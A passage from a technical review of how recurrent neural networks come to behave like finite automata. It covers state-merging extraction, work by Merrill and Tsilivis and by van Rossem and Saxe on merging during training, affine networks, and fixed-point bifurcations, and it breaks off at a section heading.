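where $U$ and $V$ are matrices of weights and $x_{i+1}$ is a vector that stands for the next symbol. They trained each network for 22 epochs on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, with the correct answer supplied after every symbol, so the training data contained some ten million labels for each language. They then checked it on 1,000 strings of 200 symbols.

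To extract an automaton, they first build a *prefix tree* from a new and much smaller set of strings. The tree has one state for each distinct beginning of a string, and each state records the network's output (accept or reject) and hidden vector at that point. For Tomita's second language, the strings 1010 and 0 would give six states, as follows.

| State | Verdict |
|---|---|
| empty string | accept |
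| 1 | reject |
| 10 | accept |
| 101 | reject |
| 1010 | accept |
| 0 | reject |

The tree only memorises its strings. It rejects 101010, for instance, because no path leads out of the state 1010.

The algorithm then goes through pairs of states and merges a pair if it passes two tests. The consistency test requires both states to have the same verdict. The similarity test requires their hidden vectors to point in nearly the same direction,

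$$\cos(h_1, h_2) = \frac{h_1 \cdot h_2}{\|h_1\|\,\|h_2\|} > 1 - \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is a tolerance that the analyst sets, usually to 0.01. A merged state inherits all the transitions of both its parts. In the example, the empty string, 10 and 1010 should merge into one state, and 1 and 101 into another. This creates a loop, and the machine now accepts 10 repeated any number of times, although its longest example had four symbols.

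The consistency test checks only the current verdict, so it would allow the histories 1 and 0 to merge. They aren't equivalent, because a further 0 completes the pattern after one but not the other. Only the similarity test can keep them apart, and only if the network gives them different vectors.

The last step is standard minimisation, which removes the redundancy left after merging. Only the merging helps the machine generalise to new strings. Minimisation never changes which strings a machine accepts, so applying it to the original tree would preserve the tree's errors.

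The tolerance matters a great deal. For the second language, Merrill and Tsilivis found that $\kappa = 0.5$ merged too much and left a machine that accepted only the empty string. At 0.4 the machine was nearly minimal. At 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to the right two. (They don't count the dead state, so their totals are sometimes one lower than those of Blair and Pollack.)

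With 300 strings in the tree, the algorithm found the correct automaton on every attempt for languages 1 to 6 and on three of five attempts for language 7, where its accuracy averaged 99.62%. A method that groups hidden vectors into a preset number of clusters did equally well on the first six languages but scored only 57% on the seventh.

### Training past perfect accuracy

All the networks reached 100% accuracy on the longer strings within one or two epochs, but the automata that Merrill and Tsilivis could extract from them kept improving. For the sixth language, the network was 100% accurate after both 2 and 20 epochs, but the extraction algorithm needed far fewer strings to recover a correct automaton from the later checkpoint. The results for the other languages were similar.

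Merrill and Tsilivis also counted the states that remained after merging and before minimisation. For languages 1 to 6, the count tended to fall gradually as training continued, with some sharp upward spikes. After enough extra epochs, the minimised automaton reached the correct size for all six. They call this *implicit merging*, and suggest that training itself may push the network to compress similar states together.

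The two results probably reflect the same change in the hidden vectors. Suppose no two vectors in the small tree above are close enough to pass the similarity test. Then no states merge, and the extracted machine still wrongly rejects 101010. A larger set of strings would add more states, making it more likely that some pair is close enough to merge and create a loop. More training could also produce such a merge with the original strings if it brought their vectors closer together.

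A shortage of hidden units can't explain the simplification here, as it did for Cleeremans and colleagues, because 100 units are far more than a language with at most four states requires. After two epochs, the networks could already handle strings twice as long as those in training, so the later simplification can't explain that ability. Some merging of states within those first epochs might explain it, but an epoch covers 100,000 strings, so checkpoints one epoch apart would miss most of the process.

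It is also unclear how abrupt the mergers were. With $\kappa$ fixed at 0.01, two vectors count as separate states when their cosine is 0.989 and as one state when it is 0.991. Clusters that tightened slowly could therefore produce the same falling curve as a series of sudden mergers. The random seeds that Merrill and Tsilivis report varied the strings used for extraction, not the training run, so their results don't show how much the curve would differ between networks.

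Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, had already described two major stages in learning and observed that recurrent networks can become true finite automata if trained long enough. They attributed this to attractors, which are sets of hidden vectors towards which the network's update pulls nearby vectors.

### Does weight growth explain it?

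Merrill and Tsilivis favour a different explanation, *saturation*, which they offer as speculation. A tanh unit that receives a total input of 0.5 outputs about 0.46. If its weights grow tenfold and the activations feeding it stay the same, the input becomes 5 and the output 0.9999. As all the weights grow, nearly every unit's output ends up close to 1 or −1. A fully saturated network with $d$ units can produce only the $2^d$ hidden vectors whose entries are each 1 or −1. Since it has finitely many hidden vectors and a fixed update rule, it is a finite automaton.

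The account also determines how strict the similarity test must be. For 100 units, two different corners have a cosine of at most 0.98, because each has length 10 and their dot product is at most 99 − 1 = 98, when they differ in only one entry. Two fully saturated vectors with a cosine above 0.98 must therefore be the same corner, so a test with any tolerance below 0.02 won't treat different corners as the same.

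Real units never quite reach 1 or −1. To allow for this, scale every vector to length 1, so that two different corners are at least $2/\sqrt{d}$ apart, and suppose that each hidden vector lies within $\varepsilon$ of its corner. Two vectors that pass the similarity test are at most $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ apart, so their corners are at most $2\varepsilon + \sqrt{2\kappa}$ apart. If this is less than $2/\sqrt{d}$, the corners must coincide, and rearranging gives

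$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \varepsilon\right).$$

With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the right-hand side is about 0.141 and $\kappa$ must be below 0.02, as before. At the usual setting of $\kappa = 0.01$, the guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.029. This is demanding, because a vector with 99 units exactly at 1 or −1 and one at 0.7 is already about 0.030 from its corner. Merrill and Tsilivis didn't need to measure $\varepsilon$ for the extraction to work, so its success doesn't show that their networks met the condition.

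The paper gives some evidence for saturation. The overall size of the networks' weights grew during training, and earlier researchers had found that trained recurrent networks become approximately saturated. The paper also mentions two other possibilities. One is the information bottleneck theory, in which a network first fits its data and then compresses its representations. The other is a link to "grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The link to grokking seems loose, because these networks generalised almost immediately and only the extraction improved late.

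A larger problem with saturation as an explanation of merging is that a finite number of states can still be very large. A network with 100 units has $2^{100}$ corners, or about $10^{30}$, and weight growth doesn't require equivalent histories to end up at the same one. Growth can even separate them. If a unit receives 0.01 after one history and −0.01 after another, its outputs are almost identical, but if both inputs grow 500-fold, the outputs go to opposite extremes. So saturation could explain why a network becomes a finite automaton without explaining why the automaton comes close to the minimal one.

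Later work has mostly borrowed the idea of saturation. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), on robot control, takes saturation as a premise and uses a similar bound to identify states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) uses recurrent networks as a step towards building automata from data, and notes that researchers have found accurate automata much harder to extract from gated networks such as LSTMs. This difficulty fits the saturation account in one respect. Merrill and Tsilivis point out that an LSTM can keep a running count, which requires infinitely many states, whereas a simple recurrent network with very large weights cannot.

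A direct test would be to take the network for the sixth language at epoch 2, multiply all its weights by a constant, and extract an automaton again. If the scaled network still classified strings correctly and extraction became as easy as at epoch 20, weight growth alone would be enough to explain the change. Another test would be to train a network with the size of its weights held fixed and see whether the number of states still falls.

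The experiments of van Rossem and Saxe indirectly test whether states merge only when units saturate at 1 and −1. Their parity network had 100 units, like those of Merrill and Tsilivis, but used the ReLU function, which turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so growing weights do not drive them towards a fixed pair of values. The network's states still merged, which van Rossem and Saxe attribute to the way gradient descent moves nearby representations that require the same outputs. Saturation is therefore not necessary for merging, although it may still help to tighten the clusters in tanh networks.

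## Recurrent networks learning parity

Merrill and Tsilivis first examined their networks after training on 100,000 strings, when the networks had almost finished learning. Van Rossem and Saxe could observe the earlier part of the process because they used a much smaller training set. They trained networks on parity with every binary string of up to ten symbols, 2,047 in all including the empty string. An epoch therefore took only 16 weight updates, and they extracted an automaton after every epoch.

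### A tree that grows and collapses

The network has 100 hidden units and computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b), \qquad y_t = V h_t + c,$$

where $W$, $U$ and $V$ are matrices of weights and $b$ and $c$ are adjustable constants. Gradient descent minimised the mean squared error for 1,000 epochs, in batches of 128 strings. There was no *regularisation*, meaning extra terms in the loss or other devices that favour simpler networks.

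The weights started at a tenth of a standard initial scale, so the untrained network retains very little of its input history. Each recurrent weight is typically about 0.01, and by a rough calculation each update shrinks the difference between two hidden vectors to about 7% of its previous size. If two ten-symbol histories differ only in their first symbol, less than a ten-billionth of the resulting difference between their hidden vectors remains at the end.

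To extract an automaton, van Rossem and Saxe count the hidden vectors after two training strings as the same state if the distance between them is less than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. The extracted automaton can therefore have anywhere from 1 to 2,047 states, while the minimal automaton has two.

At the start of training, the automaton had only a few states, with random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every history. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to a state that already existed. The loss on long strings, which had hardly changed until then, dropped suddenly and at the same moment for strings of 25, 100, 250, 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 symbols.

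A smaller machine shows why length makes no difference at that point. Suppose each of the seven histories of up to two symbols has its own state, and each three-symbol history merges with a two-symbol history of the same parity, so that 011 joins 00 and 010 joins 01. Every transition then stays within the seven states, so a string of 10,000 symbols produces no hidden vector that short strings did not already produce.

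A finite machine can still be wrong, though. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that the learned automaton must match the task if the training set contains all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's own automaton. This condition seems too weak. A machine that stores all 2,047 histories and outputs 0 for anything longer is finite and fits the training set perfectly. To rule it out, each state of the learned machine must be reached by some training string of at most nine symbols. Both one-symbol extensions of that string are then also in the training set, so fitting the training set forces every transition to be right. A network that keeps more redundant states may therefore need longer training strings.

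### Two nearby vectors

Hidden vectors in a 100-dimensional space are unlikely to coincide by accident, so something in training must bring them together. Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation relies on continuity, meaning that nearby vectors produce similar outputs. Suppose two input sequences should produce the same output, but the network currently gets only one right. Gradient descent can correct the other by changing how the network maps hidden vectors to outputs, or by moving that sequence's vector towards the one that already gives the correct output. Because of continuity, moving the vector reduces the error, sometimes faster than changing the mapping.

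The mathematics adapts a theory that van Rossem and Saxe (2024) developed in *When Representations Align* for networks without recurrence. Two histories have hidden vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $N$ is the number of continuations that the training set contains for both. For the histories 0 and 11, these continuations are all the strings of up to eight symbols, including the empty string, so $N = 511$. For each continuation $i$, a function maps the hidden vector to the network's output after it reads $i$.

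A real network's weights determine all these vectors and functions together. The theory instead treats $h_1$, $h_2$ and each output function as free variables that gradient descent can adjust directly. This assumes high *expressivity*, meaning that the network is so large and flexible that its architecture does not constrain how these variables change.

If the two vectors are close together, a straight-line approximation to each output function is good enough. Write $dh = h_2 - h_1$. The predicted outputs after continuation $i$ are then

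$$\bar{y}_i - \tfrac{1}{2} D_i\,dh \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{y}_i + \tfrac{1}{2} D_i\,dh$$

for the two histories, where $\bar{y}_i$ is the output at the midpoint and the matrix $D_i$ describes how steeply the output changes with the hidden vector. The predictions differ by $dy_i = D_i\,dh$, and they ought to differ by $dy_i^*$, the difference between the two correct outputs.

Gradient descent on the squared error moves $\bar{y}_i$ towards the average of the two correct outputs, independently of everything else. To simplify the rest, van Rossem and Saxe consider only cases in which the vectors move straight towards or away from each other, and let training proceed continuously instead of in steps. Three numbers then suffice:

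$$s = \|dh\|^2, \qquad p = \langle \|dy_i\|^2 \rangle, \qquad w = \langle \|dy_i\|^2 - dy_i \cdot dy_i^* \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the $N$ continuations. So $s$ is the squared distance between the hidden vectors, $p$ is the average squared difference between the predictions, and $w$ compares the predicted differences with the correct ones. With $q = \langle \|dy_i^*\|^2 \rangle$ for the average squared difference between the correct outputs, the equations are

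$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\frac{w}{2\tau_h},$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{w}{2}\left(\frac{s}{N\tau_y} + \frac{p}{\tau_h s}\right),$$

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{s}{4N\tau_y}(3w - p + q) - \frac{w}{4\tau_h s}(p + w).$$

Here $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ are the effective learning rates of the hidden vectors and the output functions. The equations depend on the architecture only through these two rates. A positive $w$ means the predictions differ more than they should in the relevant direction. The hidden vectors then move together, and they move apart when $w$ is negative.

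### The final distance

The first two equations contain a shortcut to the final distance. Let $r = p/s$, which measures how steeply the outputs change between the two vectors. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{w}{2N\tau_y},$$

which is a fixed multiple of $ds/dt$. The distance and the steepness therefore rise and fall together, and the quantity

$$A = s - kr, \qquad k = \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h},$$

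keeps the value it had at the start. At the end of training the predictions differ by as much as the correct outputs do, so $rs = q$. Combining the two facts gives $s(s - A) = kq$, whose non-negative solution is

$$s_{\text{final}} = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + kq}.$$

If the two histories ever require different outputs within the training set, $q$ is positive and so is the final distance. If they always require the same outputs, $q = 0$ and the formula gives either $A$ or zero, whichever is larger. The condition for a merger is therefore

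$$q = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad s(0) < k\,r(0).$$

When two histories are equivalent, training has to remove any difference between their predictions. It can do this by closing the distance between their vectors or by flattening the output functions, and it does both at once. The histories merge only if the distance reaches zero before the functions become flat. Otherwise, the error disappears and the vectors stop where they are.

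If the squared distance starts at 0.09 and the steepness at 0.04, with equal learning rates, then one shared continuation gives $k = 1$ and $A = 0.05$. The squared distance falls only to 0.05, and the histories stay separate. Three continuations with the same average steepness give $k = 3$ and $A = -0.03$, and the histories merge. Because the loss averages over continuations, each output function receives a third of the gradient it would receive with one continuation, while the hidden vector receives the average gradient from all three. More shared continuations therefore make training move the hidden vector more relative to the output functions.

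The distance between two states shrinks exponentially toward zero but never reaches it, so even in the theory an analyst needs a cutoff below which the two count as one state.

### The reduced condition and its predictions

The starting values depend on the initial weights. Let $G$ be the average factor by which one application of the recurrent update shrinks distances at the start of training, which is below 1 when the weights are small. Let $m$ be the length of the shorter history and $n$ the length of the shortest shared continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that $s(0)$ is roughly proportional to $G^m$, because the update has shrunk the distance at least $m$ times, and that $r(0)$ is roughly proportional to $G^n$ for the same reason. Substituting these into the merger condition gives

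$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m},$$

still with the requirement that the correct outputs agree. $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In the parity experiment every history has its own label, so $n = 0$ and the right-hand side is $N/G^m$.

The theory predicts that histories merge only if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training set. It also predicts that short histories tend to stay separate, because $G^m$ is not yet small, and that mergers need enough data and small enough initial weights.

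The length of the histories also changes $N$. Two histories of length $m$ share $2^{11-m} - 1$ continuations within the ten-symbol limit, which is 511 for two-symbol histories and only 7 for eight-symbol ones. With $G = 0.1$, the right-hand side still rises from about 51,000 to 700 million between these lengths, because the shrinking distance far more than offsets the fall in $N$. With $G$ above about a half, it would not rise, and longer histories would be no more likely to merge than shorter ones.

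### Which histories merged

In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of histories merged, and every pair was equivalent. Chance cannot explain this, since only about half of all pairs are equivalent. But the result gives the theory only limited support, because any cause of merging would have joined only equivalent pairs once the training loss was near zero. In parity, two histories that are not equivalent require different outputs immediately. A network that has fitted its training set can hardly give them nearly identical vectors, since the output layer would then have to turn a tiny difference into a 0 for one and a 1 for the other.

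On other tasks, the theory would allow some wrong mergers. Two ten-symbol histories share only the empty continuation within the training set, so they meet the requirement if their current outputs agree. If the task is to report the second-to-last symbol, a history ending in 00 could merge with one ending in 01, because the correct output for both is 0. After an eleventh symbol the correct outputs would differ, and the network would be wrong on one of them.

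The prediction about length is more informative, because fitting the data does not guarantee it. Van Rossem and Saxe sorted equivalent pairs by the lengths of their histories and found that mergers began only when the shorter history passed a threshold length. Even above the threshold, many equivalent pairs never merged. They suggest that some pairs never came close enough during training for the theory to apply.

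The estimate $s(0) \propto G^m$ may be part of the reason. A recurrent network adds each new symbol at full strength, so the starting distance between two histories depends on how long ago they last differed, not on their length. The histories 1100000000 and 0000000000 start very close together because the eight zeros they share at the end have shrunk the difference between them. The histories 0000000011 and 0000000000 are just as long and also equivalent, but the untrained network places them farther apart because their last symbols differ.

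If the merged pairs all came from one network's 2,047 histories, they make up only about a tenth of the 1,046,529 equivalent pairs. The final automaton therefore had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard minimisation procedure, reduced it to the two-state parity machine, so the extra states were redundant rather than wrong. Once the automaton is closed, the loss is near zero and further mergers would not change the outputs, so gradient descent does little to push the network towards the minimal automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that brains also seem to contain redundant states, and that two animals may have learned different but equivalent versions of the same procedure.

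### A boundary in data and initial weights

To test the remaining prediction, van Rossem and Saxe varied the fraction of the training strings each network received and the scale of its initial weights. Every network fitted its training strings, but accuracy on 30 strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary between these settings. Networks with large initial weights or too little data ended with a tree, while those with small initial weights and enough data ended with a closed automaton.

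This is the best evidence for the theory because it comes from changing the training conditions rather than only observing one run. The theory also offers an explanation for the effect Blair and Pollack suspected, that fuller training sets lead networks to regular languages. In the theory, more data means more shared continuations, each of which adds to the pressure on hidden vectors to move.

The boundary resembles the distinction between *lazy* and *rich* learning. In lazy learning, the network roughly keeps the hidden arrangement from its random weights and adjusts its outputs to fit. In rich learning, training reorganises the hidden vectors around the task. The formula for the final distance covers both cases. With large initial weights, $A$ dominates, and $A$ depends on the starting values. When the starting values are very small, the distance is close to $\sqrt{kq}$, which depends on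 how much the correct outputs differ.

The boundary does not establish that merging alone causes the generalisation, because changing the initial scale also affects other parts of training. A more specific test would block mergers while keeping the data and initial weights fixed.

### Why equivalent histories first move apart

The equations so far can't produce the tree. For an equivalent pair, $w$ equals $p$, which is never negative, so the distance between the two can only shrink. In the experiment, however, many equivalent pairs started close together and moved apart before merging.

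The simple model does not capture this because its reference point is always the midpoint of the two vectors, which forces them to move symmetrically. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore built a second version with a fixed reference point, so that each vector can move at its own speed. This version has nine variables instead of three, and they solved it numerically. An equivalent pair first diverges and later merges when the two learning rates differ, but the initial divergence does not occur when the rates are equal.

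A simple example with two numbers reproduces the effect. Let $h_1$ start at 0 and $h_2$ at 0.1, and suppose that both must reach 1 to give the right output. If the remaining gap to 1 shrinks as $e^{-t}$ for $h_1$ and as $e^{-3t}$ for $h_2$, then at $t = 0.5$ they are at about 0.39 and 0.80, about four times as far apart as at the start. They separate because $h_2$ approaches the same target faster, and by $t = 5$ both are within 0.01 of 1.

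The effective learning rate for a history's vector should be proportional to the history's length, because each application of the recurrent weights adds a contribution to the gradient. A ten-symbol history has ten such contributions, while a two-symbol history has only two. Consistent with this, among pairs that eventually merged in the experiment, those with a larger difference in length more often moved apart first. Van Rossem and Saxe also counted the pairs whose distance exceeded the cutoff and found that the later fall in the number of states came entirely from equivalent pairs that had separated and then come back together.

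This may not explain the whole tree. A complete tree also separates equivalent histories of equal length, such as 0000000011 and 0000000000, even though their rates should be the same. Shared weights are a likely cause. To solve parity, the network has to stop shrinking the differences that early symbols make. Because it applies the same recurrent weights to every history, this also spreads out equivalent histories. The theory cannot represent that effect because it lets each vector move freely.

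### What the theory leaves out

Treating each pair of histories separately is a drastic simplification. The 2,047 vectors influence one another through the weights, and many neighbours may pull a vector in different directions. Van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge that they ignore these global effects and interactions among more than two vectors, and ask how much the pairwise effect alone can explain. They had already named the lack of a clear path to larger datasets as a significant limitation in their 2024 paper.

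They checked the linear approximation, which could easily have failed once pairs began to move apart. They compared the linear term with the next term in the expansion of the output function for 100 randomly chosen pairs. The linear term stayed larger on average throughout training, and for merging pairs it was at least ten times as large.

The theory also contains no noise or regularisation. This is partly a strength, since it shows that mergers don't require either. But the experiment used random batches and finite steps, and step size can matter. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) examines linear recurrent networks in a setting where all the best solutions behave identically up to the training length and differ only beyond it. The learning rate influences which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. A continuous-time theory cannot account for this because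 it has no step size.

The number of states also depends on the extraction method. Van Rossem and Saxe found that the average distance between hidden vectors grew throughout training, so pairs did not fall below the cutoff simply because all the vectors had moved closer together. This reasoning holds if the cutoff stays fixed, as they describe it. If an analyst instead recalculated it at each epoch as 1% of a growing standard deviation, two vectors could be counted as merged without moving.

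A cutoff can also group vectors inconsistently. If three vectors lie in a row, each 0.8 of the cutoff from the next, the middle one counts as the same state as both neighbours, but the outer two count as different states. Tight, well-separated clusters avoid this problem, so it matters most in the middle of the merging phase, when clusters are still forming. The exact number of states at that stage is less reliable than the rise and fall of the curve.

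### Other tasks and other networks

Parity is an unusually symmetrical task, so van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on randomly generated automata with one to seven states. They built each automaton from its start state, sending each transition to a new state with probability 0.75 and otherwise to an existing one. They show one example in detail and describe the others as qualitatively similar. A parity network with tanh units instead of ReLU also grew a tree and then merged its states. A parity network with a deliberate jump in its output function did the same, although its training was noisier. This suggests that outputs need to vary smoothly only on average.

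These repetitions used different settings from the original, with an initial weight scale of 0.1 for the ReLU network, 0.025 for the random automata and 0.01 for the tanh network. The theory prescribes smaller weights for mergers, so the results show that the sequence occurs in other settings, but not that it occurs at the original scale.

The pattern only partly carried over to transformers. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer to subtract modulo 96, a standard task for studying grokking, and counted states in the hidden activations and in the pattern of attention weights every 250 epochs. The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much as the number of states in the recurrent network had, but the hidden activations showed no clear merging. Modular addition gave the same contrast, with the number of hidden states still increasing. The *values*, the vectors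 that attention averages, showed something like merging, but the *keys*, which help determine where attention goes, did not.

The transformer counts depend heavily on the cutoff. Van Rossem and Saxe set it at 1.25 times the largest distance between any two vectors before training, which guarantees a count of one at the start. They report that a much larger or smaller cutoff gave either a single state or the maximum number at every epoch. Even a real merger of attention patterns would mean something different from a merger in a recurrent network. Two histories that share a hidden vector in a recurrent network will keep sharing one if they receive the same further inputs, but two inputs with the same attention pattern may still carry different information forward.

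Van Rossem and Saxe present the pairwise effect as one that any smooth, expressive network can show, but their earlier work reveals a limit. In 2024 they tested the theory on exclusive-or, which is parity for two symbols presented together. The theory predicts that, with small initial weights, the two inputs that require a 1 merge, and so do the two that require a 0. Both pairs merged in a 20-layer network, but only one pair merged in a two-layer network. The two-layer network could still solve the task, so the ability to compute the right answer is not enough for the theory to hold.

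Architecture also affects whether merged states stay merged. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, studied *affine* recurrent networks, in which each symbol multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Such a network can solve parity exactly with one hidden number that starts at 1, changes sign on a 1 and stays the same on a 0, but it cannot correct errors in that number. Reading two 1s must leave both 1 and −1 unchanged, and the only map of the form $h \mapsto ah + b$ that does so has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. If an error has changed the number from 1 to 0.9, it is still 0.9 after the two symbols, and later errors add to the first. Chung and colleagues prove more generally that an affine network that preserves its states exactly cannot shrink errors in the directions that separate those states.

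The networks were trained on strings of up to 60 symbols, then tested for the longest strings, up to 1,000 symbols, on which accuracy stayed at 90% or more. Networks with tanh units reached 1,000 on parity and on two harder tasks. A plain linear network reached at most 100 on parity. Several other affine designs reached 1,000 on parity, so the lack of error correction doesn't cause failure at any particular length. Most of these designs fell well short of 1,000 on the harder tasks.

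*Affine* networks can also learn the correct automaton but fail on longer strings because of their added vector. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) compares linear recurrent networks with and without this vector. The networks with it fitted strings of 32 symbols but failed on longer ones, while the networks without it learned the exact automaton and tracked it for 512 symbols. When the researchers removed the vector from trained networks without retraining them, 18 of 20 runs on parity and three permutation tasks generalised exactly. Those networks had learned the correct transitions during training, but extracting an automaton from their full hidden vectors could have missed them.

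The ReLU network of van Rossem and Saxe is not affine, because each unit outputs zero when its input is negative. It can therefore pull slightly different vectors back together, although it isn't guaranteed to. Its success on strings of 10,000 symbols suggests that it does, since the 1% cutoff allows small differences that could otherwise have grown over a thousand times as many steps as in any training string. The pairwise theory describes how training brings two vectors close, but not how the trained update keeps them close.

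## Sudden changes in a recurrent network's fixed points

*Stable fixed points* can keep nearby hidden vectors together in a trained recurrent network. A fixed point is a hidden vector that the update leaves unchanged, and it is stable if nearby vectors return to it. The vectors that end up at a stable fixed point make up its *basin of attraction*. A network with two stable fixed points can store one bit, because an undisturbed vector stays in whichever basin it starts in. A network with small initial weights usually has only one stable fixed point, so training has to create the others.

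### One unit and one bit

The tanh version of the parity machine has one hidden number, and on reading a 0 it applies

$$h' = \tanh(wh).$$

When $h$ is small, $\tanh(wh)$ is close to $wh$, so each step roughly multiplies $h$ by $w$. At $w = 0.9$, zero is the only fixed point, and every starting value shrinks towards it. At $w = 1.5$, small nonzero values grow in magnitude until the flattening of $\tanh$ stops them at the two resting values described earlier, near 0.86 and −0.86. Zero is still a fixed point, but it is no longer stable.

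The slope of the update at a stable point $h^*$ is $w(1 - h^{*2})$, so a small error shrinks by this factor at every step.

| $w$ | Stable fixed points | Error left after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% |
| 1.01 | ±0.17 | 98% |
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 82% |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 39% |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 17% |

The change at $w = 1$ is a *pitchfork* bifurcation, in which one stable point loses its stability and two new stable points branch off from it. The new points start at zero and move apart continuously as $w$ increases, so a small increase in $w$ across 1 noticeably changes the hidden number only after a long string. If the hidden number starts at 0.5, then after 1,000 steps it is below 0.0001 at $w = 0.99$ and about 0.17 at $w = 1.01$.

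New states can also appear away from the old ones. Adding a constant $b$ to the unit's input gives $h' = \tanh(1.5h + b)$. At $b = -0.3$ the unit has one fixed point, which is negative. As $b$ rises past about −0.21, a stable and an unstable fixed point appear together near 0.58 in a *saddle-node* bifurcation.

Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) observed both kinds of bifurcation in an 81-unit network as it learned to store patterns, in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*. A pitchfork at time 6.5 replaced the single resting state with two. Saddle-node bifurcations added two more at about 22.9 and another four at 35.9. The network learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, rather than by gradient descent.

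### Transitions between stored states

Two stable points are enough memory for parity, but to act as an automaton the network must also move to the right state on each symbol. In a standard network, the input only adds to what a unit receives, giving $h' = \tanh(1.5h + b)$ with a different $b$ for each symbol. Suppose one symbol adds 2, another adds −2 and the rest add nothing. If $h$ is at 0.86, the −2 symbol sends it to about −0.61, and symbols that add nothing then move it toward −0.86. The unit therefore remembers which of the two special symbols came last.

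No choice of $b$ makes the network compute parity. Parity requires a 1 to swap the two states, but $\tanh(1.5h + b)$ rises with $h$, so the higher of two starting values always leads to the higher result. The earlier parity machine avoids this problem because a 1 reverses the sign of $h$. A standard network would need more units to compute parity.

The transitions can require far more neurons than the states. *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks* (2008) builds automata by hand, with one stable state for each state of the machine and an extra neuron for each transition. Built this way, the 60-state group machine would need 3,600 transition neurons.

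Tino, Horne and colleagues proposed treating a network as several dynamical systems, one for each input symbol, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1995). If a symbol leaves an automaton in the same state, that symbol's update should have a stable fixed point for the state. If repeating a symbol takes the automaton through a cycle of states, the update should have a stable orbit that visits the corresponding regions in turn. In the parity machine, the update for 0 has two such fixed points, one for each state, and the update for 1 has an orbit that alternates between the two states' regions. Tino and colleagues found these structures in small networks trained to copy automata.

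Casey (1996) proved part of this in general in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*. If a network recognises a regular language and tolerates a little noise, every loop in the minimal automaton must have a corresponding attractor in the network, though the attractor need not be a single point. Training with noise seems to encourage such attractors. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) found in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* that a small amount of noise in the activation function drove units towards saturation. The hidden vectors formed clusters and returned to them after random disturbances.

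Tino and colleagues also tracked fixed points during training, on a machine with four states in a row, A to D. The symbol $b$ moves it one state along until it reaches D, and $a$ leaves it where it is, so a faithful network needs four stable fixed points under $a$. A network with two state units had one such point at the start, two by epoch 59, three at epoch 225 and two again from epoch 512. These last two represented A and D.

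The network still gave the right outputs on its training set, which had runs of up to five $a$s. After one or two $b$s, its vector lay near the boundary between the two basins. Vectors there move slowly past an unstable fixed point before heading for A or D, so the outputs stayed right during short runs of $a$s but became wrong during long ones. A network with three state units formed all four fixed points, through three separate bifurcations, and generalised correctly.

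### Gradients at a bifurcation

Kenji Doya pointed out in 1992 that even a one-unit network can undergo a saddle-node bifurcation during training by gradient descent, making the loss jump. Later experiments gave conflicting results on how closely bifurcations and jumps in performance were linked. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) proved a link for one class of ReLU networks.

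Their first theorem concerns a stable fixed point or cycle that runs off to infinity as the weights approach a critical value. At that value, the gradient of the loss becomes infinite. A single ReLU unit shows why. While $h$ is positive, let its update be $h' = ah + b$, with $b$ positive and $a$ between 0 and 1. The fixed point is $b/(1-a)$, and its rate of change with respect to $a$ is

$$\frac{b}{(1-a)^2}.$$

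With $b = 1$, raising $a$ from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the fixed point from 10 to 100 and raises its sensitivity to $a$ from 100 to 10,000. A training step of ordinary size can then change the network's behaviour completely. This cannot happen in a tanh network, because its activations stay between −1 and 1.

The second theorem covers a *border collision*, in which a fixed point or cycle reaches the boundary where some unit switches on or off, and changes character or disappears. The gradient then vanishes, so the weights may get almost no signal about which way to move.

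Eisenmann and colleagues wrote an algorithm called SCYFI to find these events in real training runs. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay on, so for any guess about which units are on, solving a linear equation gives a candidate fixed point. If the candidate's signs match the guess, it is a fixed point of the network. If not, the algorithm uses the candidate's on-off pattern as its next guess. It finds cycles similarly, guessing one pattern for each step. A network with $M$ switching units has $2^M$ patterns, but the search usually needed to try only a tiny fraction of them.

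They applied SCYFI to a network with 272 adjustable parameters as it learned to reproduce the voltage of a rodent brain cell. The loss curve had several steep jumps. At one of them, a network that already imitated the cell well underwent the first kind of bifurcation, and its activations ran off towards minus infinity. So a bifurcation can also destroy what a network has learned. Generalised teacher forcing, a training method that partly replaces the network's hidden state with one inferred from the data, provably prevents this kind of bifurcation when suitably adjusted. In their example, it gave a smooth loss curve and a much lower final loss.

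### Two sub-tasks at one bifurcation

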